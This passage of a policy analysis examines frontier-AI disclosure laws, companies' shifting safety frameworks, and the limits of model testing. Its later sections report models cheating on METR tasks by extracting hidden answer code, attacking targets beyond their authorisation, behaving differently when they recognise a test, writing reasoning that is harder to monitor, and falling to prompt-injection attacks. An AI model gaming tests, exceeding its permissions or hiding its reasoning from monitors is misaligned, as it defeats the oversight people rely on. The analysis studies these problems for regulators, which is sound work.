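Nobody can tell whether this is mass disobedience, because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The law covers software that replaces human judgement or outweighs the other factors in a decision. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties, just because one says it gives the software's score less weight. Wright and colleagues therefore use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer has broken the law.

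The published audits could also mislead when data was missing. They report an "impact ratio", the rate at which the software selects people from one group divided by the rate for the most successful group. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. But suppose another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, all of them were women, and the software advanced only five. The true rate for women would be 50 out of 150, and the ratio would drop to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8 in this way.

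Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so even a terrible one doesn't break the law. But publishing it might help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case. Wright and his co-authors point out that such a case could cost far more than the fine for publishing nothing, which they put at no more than $547,500 a year. An employer with biased software could therefore be better off ignoring the law.

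The city did little to change that calculation. It waited for complaints, and Wright and his co-authors knew of none when they published. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that officials had trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed nothing. The website AI Audits USA reports that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same group.

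Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some employers to avoid hiring software altogether, even though the city wasn't enforcing it. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because no law requires an audit of the human recruiters who read their applications instead.

Frontier AI laws avoid part of this problem. Whether they apply depends mainly on how much computation a developer used, which is harder to dispute than how much a score counted in a hiring decision. There are also few enough frontier developers for a regulator to list them. But something like null compliance could easily affect incident reports. If a developer sends California no reports for a year, its models may have had no incidents, its monitoring may have missed one, or its lawyers may have decided that an event didn't meet the law's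 definition.

### What tobacco and oil companies kept private

The tobacco and oil companies in the California report are better precedents for a company that discovers a grave danger and wants to hide it, which none of these cases involves. Those companies publicly cast doubt on what their own research had shown. Bommasani and colleagues quote a tobacco executive who wrote, "Doubt is our product." In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down climate risks and misrepresented what scientists had said.

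The tobacco companies' evidence became public only through lawsuits. By 1998, when the four largest American manufacturers settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general, the companies had been contradicting their own research for more than four decades. Their settlement payments over the next 25 years came to an estimated $200–240 billion.

A duty to publish internal risk assessments might have shortened that period, but companies might also have responded with carefully worded summaries that still stressed doubt. SB 53 addresses this danger by banning misleading statements and protecting whistleblowers, and the AI Office can demand a company's documents without waiting for a lawsuit. But nobody tried these measures on tobacco companies in time to show how well they would have worked.

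### When disclosure changes behaviour

Disclosure seems to work best when people can compare what different companies disclose. Los Angeles County inspected restaurants, scored them all on the same scale and put each result on a standard card. During 1998 some cities in the county still let restaurants choose whether to display the card. Jin and Leslie found that scores improved almost as much there as in cities where the card was compulsory. Economists explain this by noting that restaurants with an A want to show it, so diners assume that a restaurant with no card on display got a B or worse. Restaurants with a B then show theirs too, and so on down the grades. The owners may also have expected the card to become compulsory soon, as it did in most cities.

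Frontier developers have no common scale for risk. Each sets its own danger levels and may choose different tests, so readers can't rank their models by risk, and a developer that publishes little doesn't look obviously worse than one that publishes a long report using its own categories. Standard tests could change this, but they would also have to measure the right thing consistently. An earlier study by Ho found that New York's restaurant inspectors differed so much from one another that the city's grades were unreliable.

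The audience also needs a choice. A diner can walk past a restaurant with a C grade, but someone who needs a job will probably apply whatever software the employer uses, even if she finds the notice. The victims of an AI-assisted attack would have even less choice, since they may never have used the model. For the gravest risks, the information needs to reach a government that can intervene. Under the European system most of it goes to the AI Office, so evidence about consumers is of little use in judging that system.

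The restaurant grades were informative because they were based on independent checks. Government inspectors, whom the owners didn't choose, visited each restaurant about twice a year, mostly at random times. New York also required independent audits of hiring software, but employers hired the auditors, and neither group usually had direct access to the vendor's system or training data. Evaluators of frontier models work under similar conditions when a developer chooses them and controls what they see. The Code of Practice requires more access than New York did, while SB 53 requires no outside evaluation.

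Frontier AI differs from these fields most in how rarely the worst harm occurs. Los Angeles had between 309 and 431 hospital admissions for food-borne illness a year from 1995 to 1999, and even that was too few to show whether the cards worked. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader explain that a handful of outbreaks cause most of the admissions, so the numbers vary widely for reasons unrelated to policy. They found that the more reliable methods couldn't detect even a substantial effect.

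Legislators may have to judge whether their law is working before any AI catastrophe has happened, and the absence of one is very weak evidence that it works. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year without a law, and that a good law would halve it to 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, if the law does nothing, and 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, if it works. Someone who initially gave the law a 50% chance of working should, after ten years without a catastrophe, raise that only to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.82), or about 53%.

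Regulators can instead count lesser events, such as successful attacks on safeguards or escapes from test environments. This is reasonable for cyberattacks, because small incidents are common and resemble large ones, and officials could track the numbers much as health departments tracked salmonella. It is less reliable for biological weapons, because regulators may learn little about the one competent group that gets through by counting blocked questions about pathogens. For loss of control, nobody knows whether the minor cases developers notice are a good guide to a major one, especially if a more capable model would be better at avoiding notice.

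## What AI companies disclose, and whether they keep to it

Several groups of outside researchers have scored frontier developers using what the companies publish. Some measure how much a company discloses, while others judge how good its safety policy is on paper or whether readers can tell when the policy changes. They mostly have to rely on the companies' own accounts of what happens inside.

### Falling transparency scores

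*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company earns credit for each kind of information it discloses adequately, such as where its training data came from, how much energy it used or how it tested for risks. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little benefit in a high one.

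Part of the fall is probably real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores dropped by about 15 points on average, with drops ranging from 2 points (Amazon) to 37 (Mistral), so low-scoring newcomers can't explain the whole decline.

But the index also changed, as its designers rewrote many of the indicators for 2025. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, but in 2025 the researchers had to write the reports for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, so some of the decline may reflect less cooperation with the index.

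Most of the indicators have little to do with catastrophic risk. The ones that do show that companies tend to publish the results of risk tests but say little about how they ran them. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't tell whether a good result reflects how the model behaves or what it has memorised.

### Low grades for safety

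For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gave the graders public documents and companies' answers to a survey, collected up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
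|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F |

Mistral finished last even though it is based in the EU and has signed the whole Code of Practice. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral told the news agency AFP the index doesn't suit a developer of open models. The Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's duties only two months after the index stopped collecting evidence, so the grade is little evidence of whether enforcement works.

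The grades also depend a good deal on who gives them. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and not all of them graded every area. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be made safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey, and four of the nine didn't. A company can therefore lose credit for disagreeing with the graders or for not answering the survey. The index has also gained two indicators since December, on military use and on the handling of incidents, so earlier and later grades aren't fully comparable.

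A deeper limitation, which the institute acknowledges, is that it can't distinguish a company that does little about safety from one that says little about it, and has to assume that official reports are true. Still, the reviewers found some gaps that don't depend on how the scores are weighted. No company had run a controlled uplift study with its flagship model in the index, and almost none had arranged a genuinely independent review of its safety tests.

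### Changes that readers don't hear about

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) covers only safety frameworks. It scores twelve of them against 65 criteria for good risk management, with scores from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve for each criterion would score only 52%. This is a problem for the EU's Code, which defines best practice as whatever developers themselves accept as best.

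A score describes a framework as it stood on one day, and companies keep rewriting their frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of successive versions, commitment by commitment. For each change that affected what the company had promised, Zhu checked whether the company's own account of the revision disclosed it.

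Companies published an account of the changes for eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, and the companies did not clearly identify 252 of them (64%). For 134 of these, they mentioned the general subject, for instance by saying that they had made their safeguard requirements less prescriptive, but did not say which commitment had changed or in which direction. They left out the other 118 (30% of all the changes).

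Excluding new commitments, 75% of the changes across the twelve revisions weakened a promise, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies did not clearly announce 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a promise. The table shows seven of the revisions.

| Revision | Material changes | Promises weakened, removed or moved | Changes clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|
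| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 28 |
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 42 | 30 | 18 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 14 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 27 |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 3 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 44 | 24 | 0 |

A small edit made one of Google DeepMind's danger thresholds vaguer. The threshold, for models that speed up AI research, originally gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The new version refers only to substantial acceleration from "historical rates", though the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its capability levels. An outsider could at least have argued about whether progress had doubled, but it is much harder to show that an acceleration is "substantial".

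The study has one large weakness. Claude, a model made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study, did the first round of classification and the repeat checks, and no person other than Zhu classified the changes independently. When two other versions of Claude classified a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was clearly or only partly announced, although the overall rates moved by only a few points. Zhu also draws no conclusion about motive. Employees who write a summary may describe the changes they had in mind and overlook the rest.

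SB 53 and the Code both require only a general explanation of the changes. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction, which they could do by publishing a marked-up copy. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for its largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0.

xAI's record raises a more direct legal question. Zhu found no account of any kind for its revision of June 2026, five months after SB 53 began to require large developers to publish a justification. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law, and SB 53 doesn't define a "material modification", so the company might argue that none of the 44 changes was one. With 24 promises weakened, removed or moved, that would be a difficult argument.

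### Whether the laws increased disclosure

The transparency index can't show this. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models its scores are based on, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and all of them came out before the EU's duties took effect in August 2025. The index appeared a few weeks before SB 53 took effect.

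The safety index covers a more useful period and reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. Its reviewers received the relevant provisions of SB 53 and the Code as background, but weren't asked to grade compliance. None of these studies checks a company clause by clause against either set of rules.

The timing suggests that the laws had some influence, but companies were already starting to publish safety policies voluntarily. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, several began in September 2023, and sixteen promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish them. Since SB 53 largely copied what careful companies already did, more of that behaviour is weak evidence that the law caused it.

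Zhu compared revisions made before and after SB 53 took effect. Companies did not clearly announce 60% of the changes in the three earlier revisions and 67% in the five later ones. With so few revisions, the difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the duty to justify changes made them easier to notice.

The best evidence that the law has had an effect is Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, which probably wouldn't exist otherwise. It is separate from the company's better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. In it, Anthropic promises to publish justifications for material updates within 30 days. Zhu found the wording of this promise almost identical to SB 53's. Anthropic went beyond the law by adding a list of changes to each version, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can't check whether the lists are accurate.

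To show that the law caused a rise in disclosure, researchers would need to compare the companies it covers with companies it doesn't. They could score both groups on the same indicators before and after the law applied, much as Ho and colleagues used neighbouring counties to test the effect of restaurant grades. But few frontier AI companies could serve as the comparison group, because nearly all the leading American developers have to comply with both systems. Signatories of the EU's Code did score slightly higher than other companies in the transparency index, but companies that are already open may be more willing to sign. Most of the signatories' advantage came from information about matters such as usage policies.

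### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

SB 53 makes a company follow its own framework, so the law's force depends on what the company wrote in it. A dispute over this arose within weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to be rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

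*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the complaint that followed. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release, which would mean it had broken SB 53.

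OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", but said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report released with the model. It said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy in its tests, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. It had relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

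Critics rejected both parts of the defence. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and thought the rule was clear. (Encode's founder was one of the seven graders of the safety index.) The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had topped rankings for completing tasks on its own. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

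The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It doesn't appear to have announced any finding on the complaint since. The Midas Project can't take the matter to court itself.

The Attorney General would find this case harder to prove than a plain broken promise, because a court would first have to decide what the promise meant. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but they also tend to read an unclear rule in the defendant's favour when it carries a penalty. SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. If courts favour the company, other developers will have a good reason to write vague frameworks.

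Even if the rule's meaning were settled, the court would need to know how autonomous the model was, and OpenAI chose and ran the tests. The explanation in the safety report doesn't resolve the problem either. If it changed the rule, OpenAI had to publish a revised framework with a justification; otherwise, the original text has to support the explanation.

Publication did have one benefit in this episode. It let a small group compare a company's promise with its release report and raise a plausible objection within about a week.

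### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Companies can also rewrite their commitments. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The safety index describes the replacement as a promise to consider a pause, on conditions that depend on competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

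Anthropic justified the change by pointing to competition. It argued that if one careful company stops while others continue, the less careful ones set the pace of development, and the world may end up no safer. The careful company would also lose its place at the frontier, where it can study the most capable models and influence how others behave.

This is a reasonable argument about a pause by one company. Withdrawing a promise openly also has some merit compared with breaking it under pressure later. But if every developer waits for its competitors, nobody pauses, even when all of them would prefer to. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned their pledges. By the summer Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a slowdown, but neither offered to go first. They would support one only if well-resourced companies in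 several countries stopped at the same time and could verify it.

One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet the panel still gave the company its highest grade for a framework. Stuart Russell, another panel member, goes further in the Future of Life Institute's summary, saying that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. This is his interpretation of the new policies, and the companies have not announced such a plan.

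SB 53 probably did nothing to prevent the change. Anthropic keeps its Frontier Compliance Framework as a separate document for its legal duties, so the pledge to pause may never have been binding in California. Even if it had been, the company could have removed it by publishing the new text with a justification. Companies may learn from this to keep an ambitious document for the public and a narrower one for legal compliance. They have a strong incentive to do so, because a company that promises more than its competitors under SB 53 has more ways to violate the law.

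Commitments can also move the other way. Zhu found that Anthropic had moved its promises about security audits from the Responsible Scaling Policy to the compliance framework without saying so. Zhu counts such moves among the weakenings because readers may lose track of the promise. But a promise in the compliance framework may be easier for the Attorney General to enforce.

Anthropic has signed the EU's Code, which leaves it less discretion, at least formally. Anthropic must explain to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable, but it also decides what is acceptable, so the Code doesn't restore the old pledge.

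About six weeks after version 3.0 of its policy took effect, Anthropic decided not to release Mythos to the public. The company had just given itself more freedom to go ahead, so readers couldn't have predicted the decision from how the policy had changed.

### The model OpenAI kept back

OpenAI made a similar choice in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal.

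No public account appears to credit a law with the decision. After its agents attacked an outside company that summer, OpenAI had plenty of other reasons for caution, including possible lawsuits and the loss of customers' trust. The laws may still have contributed. To release the model in California, OpenAI would have had to publish a summary of its risk assessment, and in Europe it would have had to explain to the AI Office why the risk was acceptable. Managers who expect to write those documents may decide not to release the model. Establishing whether that happened here would require internal records or accounts from people inside the company.

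The case also shows a gap in the public record, because SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report for a model that is never released. The state may learn about such a model from the confidential summaries on internal use, but the public has to rely on the company or the press. Anyone who judges developers only by their release reports will miss the times they withheld a model and the problems that led them to do so.

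### Promises that outsiders can check

Anyone can check some duties from published documents, such as whether a company has a framework, whether it covers the subjects the law lists and whether a report appeared by the release date. Comparing a framework with its older versions also shows whether a threshold has moved. But a framework doesn't show whether monitoring software was running while engineers used a model internally. Bengio and colleagues found that outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks remained limited, and that there was no standard form of external audit.

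Even an honest disclosure can be hard to interpret. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its outside tests related to internal use, and it said that the tests had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The reviewers rightly criticised this. Competitors that said nothing avoided that criticism, though they may have done the same or worse. Voluntary disclosure can therefore penalise candour, which is an argument for making every company answer the same question.

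*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) is more optimistic about written reports. It accepts that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if nobody can check, but argues that developers have little incentive to do so, because the reports stay on file and regulators can use them against a company if its claims later turn out to be false.

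That argument is most convincing when something goes visibly wrong and an investigator has a reason to compare the company's report with what happened. It is less convincing when a company takes a risk and no harm follows, because nobody then makes the comparison. Similarly, the tobacco companies' public statements did them little damage until lawsuits exposed their internal research.

For a frontier developer, the equivalent evidence would be test logs, internal messages and staff testimony. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, the most useful evidence would be the full results of OpenAI's autonomy tests and a record of how its Safety Advisory Group interpreted them. The Midas Project has no power to compel OpenAI to hand over either.

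## What tests of models and safeguards can show a regulator

The AI Office, unlike the Midas Project, could demand OpenAI's autonomy results, but it would still have to work out what they prove. Both laws rely on roughly four kinds of test, which developers run or commission. Capability tests measure what a model can do, and studies with human participants measure how much it helps people do a task. Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get past a model's refusals and filters. Behaviour tests put a model in a situation where it could act against its instructions and record whether it does.

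### How the scoring of cheating changed a result

METR measures capability with over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR records how consistently a model finishes each task, then calculates the length of task the model can complete half the time, called its "50% time horizon".

In June 2026 METR tried this on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but METR (2026) also published what happens under two other rules:

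| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given; the tasks can't reliably measure so long a horizon |

None of these rules is obviously right, because a model that steals an answer may or may not be able to do the work itself. Excluding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit in the second row exceeds five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

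The way cheating is scored matters for any safety framework with a numerical threshold. Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below the threshold under METR's usual rule and above it under either of the others. If the framework didn't specify how to score cheating, the developer could choose a rule after seeing the results.

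METR still concluded, from the long-term trend and other test scores supplied by OpenAI, that the model's software and research abilities weren't significantly beyond those of the best models at the time, and that it wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. This is a reasonable expert judgement, but a regulator shouldn't treat it as an independent measurement. METR had also signed a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

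Some capability tests fail because they become too easy. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The perfect score showed Astra's minimum ability but not its limit. OpenAI was also concerned that a model may have seen test material in training, known as contamination, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported.

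### What a trial with beginners could rule out

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on this trial, the largest of its kind so far. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. Participants received training only in safety and had to work out for themselves which materials they needed.

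Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models available included OpenAI's o3, which had scored higher than 94% of experts on a written test of troubleshooting virology protocols. A model's high score on such a test evidently doesn't mean that a beginner can use its knowledge in a laboratory. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

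The trial makes it unlikely that models of that generation could turn many beginners into competent virologists within two months, since 73 of the 77 people with access to them failed. It is much less informative about smaller effects. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Few people in either group succeeded, so the 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

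There were signs of a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

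The trial also can't rule out that AI models would help people who already have some training, or that later models and specialised tools would help. The tasks left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, so the results can't show whether a participant could have carried out a whole project alone. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, but the EU's Code expects a model report by the day of release. A developer relying on such a trial would therefore usually have to cite one on an older model.

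One of the trial's two funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body set up by AI developers. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, though Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main analysis before they knew who was in which group, which makes it harder for anyone to influence the result.

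### How well safeguards hold

Developers test safeguards by attacking them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an agent will read while working for someone else. The share of attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so the share that succeeded fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

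That is progress, but as with layered filters, an attacker who keeps trying may still get through. OpenAI uses a more demanding test for requests for harmful help. The attacker can adapt to the model's answers, and the model fails if it gives unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. Astra did better than its predecessors on this test too. The number of attempts or hours of expert work needed to get through is more useful to a regulator than the share of isolated attacks that fail.

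Bengio and colleagues found that attacks were becoming more difficult, and Astra's later results suggest the same, but neither finding shows that a skilled and patient attacker would fail. If a developer trains its model against the same attacker it uses for testing, a good score partly shows that the model has learned to resist that attacker. OpenAI reduced this problem in one set of tests by taking half of the attacks from an attacker it had not used in training.

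Even a sound safeguard test can go out of date without anyone noticing. A public model name covers trained parameters, hidden instructions, filters and server software, and a company can change any of them while keeping the name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tracked a configuration label that OpenAI attaches to its models' answers. In 69,600 observations of six model names over two months, no name stayed reliably tied to one configuration, even when it specified a dated version. Many of the changes may have been harmless, such as new server software. But an official who reads in July that a model passed a safeguard test in March can't tell from its name whether it still has the same filters.

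### Two tests of the same tendency

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will go beyond what it is authorised to do when given a very hard or impossible task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked something other than its authorised target in 48% of cases, and that Astra did so in none.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tested Astra in a similar situation and got a different result. It simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, though no real system was within reach. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

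So a result of 0% in one test didn't carry over to another test of much the same tendency. Six days after the launch, OpenAI amended the system card to say that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. Tests can also miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves in none of 500 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6% at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate would mean 6,000 failures over a million real tasks, if those tasks resemble the test.

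The Institute's result is also open to question, because Astra often considered in its written reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and was sometimes right. If it attacks outsiders only when it correctly concludes that they aren't real, the 12% is a poor guide to how it would treat real ones. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking unauthorised actions. The Institute was running further experiments to find out how much this belief affects Astra's behaviour.

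### Models that recognise a test

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. It could make any test that involves a model's choices unreliable, because a model that detects a test may behave differently during it than in real use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model was shown 413 records from tests mixed with 333 from real use and asked which were which. Its score was how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI families. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on how well the models recognise tests unprompted, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked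 is unlikely to do so without being asked. The scores are an upper limit only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, and there is less evidence on whether it does. In November 2026, cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* examined the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Using tools that read a model's internal state, Anthropic had judged that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, the company gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse.

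A small outside experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can make a large difference to its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave another new Anthropic model a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and the figures come from a single environment, so peralice calls the finding very tentative.

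OpenAI researchers have found that a test can also make models look less safe than they are, the opposite of what these results suggest. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study from November that compared six models' results on a test of heeding warnings with their conduct in similar real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The reason seems to be what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of the runs in which they correctly guessed that they should heed warnings, but in only 22.8% of those in which they thought the test measured resistance to malicious instructions, which would make a warning something to ignore. The test and real cases were only approximately matched, but a regulator clearly can't correct for evaluation awareness by marking every good result down by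 a fixed amount.

More realistic tests help somewhat. OpenAI had Astra continue 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff's work, using simulated tools. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations as seriously misaligned, for example for deleting data without permission, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Yet Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic also uses real internal records in its tests, but concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect.

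### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Testers know about much of this because current models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. This reasoning also helps investigators after an accident. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said that reading it was one of the only ways they could piece together the attack on Hugging Face.

This source of evidence is getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's and less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI also tested whether models could follow arbitrary rules about how they wrote their reasoning, because a model that can do this might also be able to disguise its reasoning. For reasoning of moderate length, Astra followed the rules 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%.

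OpenAI points out that its most worrying results come from experiments in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and monitors that also see the model's actions catch much more. OpenAI says it won't accept further decline beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well, but the system card doesn't give a number for that limit.

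METR had described the difficulty about two months earlier. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct somewhat reassuring because the misconduct was so easy to see, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR said it could become more concerned if later models showed much less misconduct, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra then showed less misconduct in most of OpenAI's tests, and its reasoning was harder to read. OpenAI may have trained a better-behaved model, and its monitoring of real use gives that explanation some support. METR's point was that tests before release can't establish whether a model behaves better or has learned to hide its misconduct, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

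### Whether tests of behaviour can verify safety

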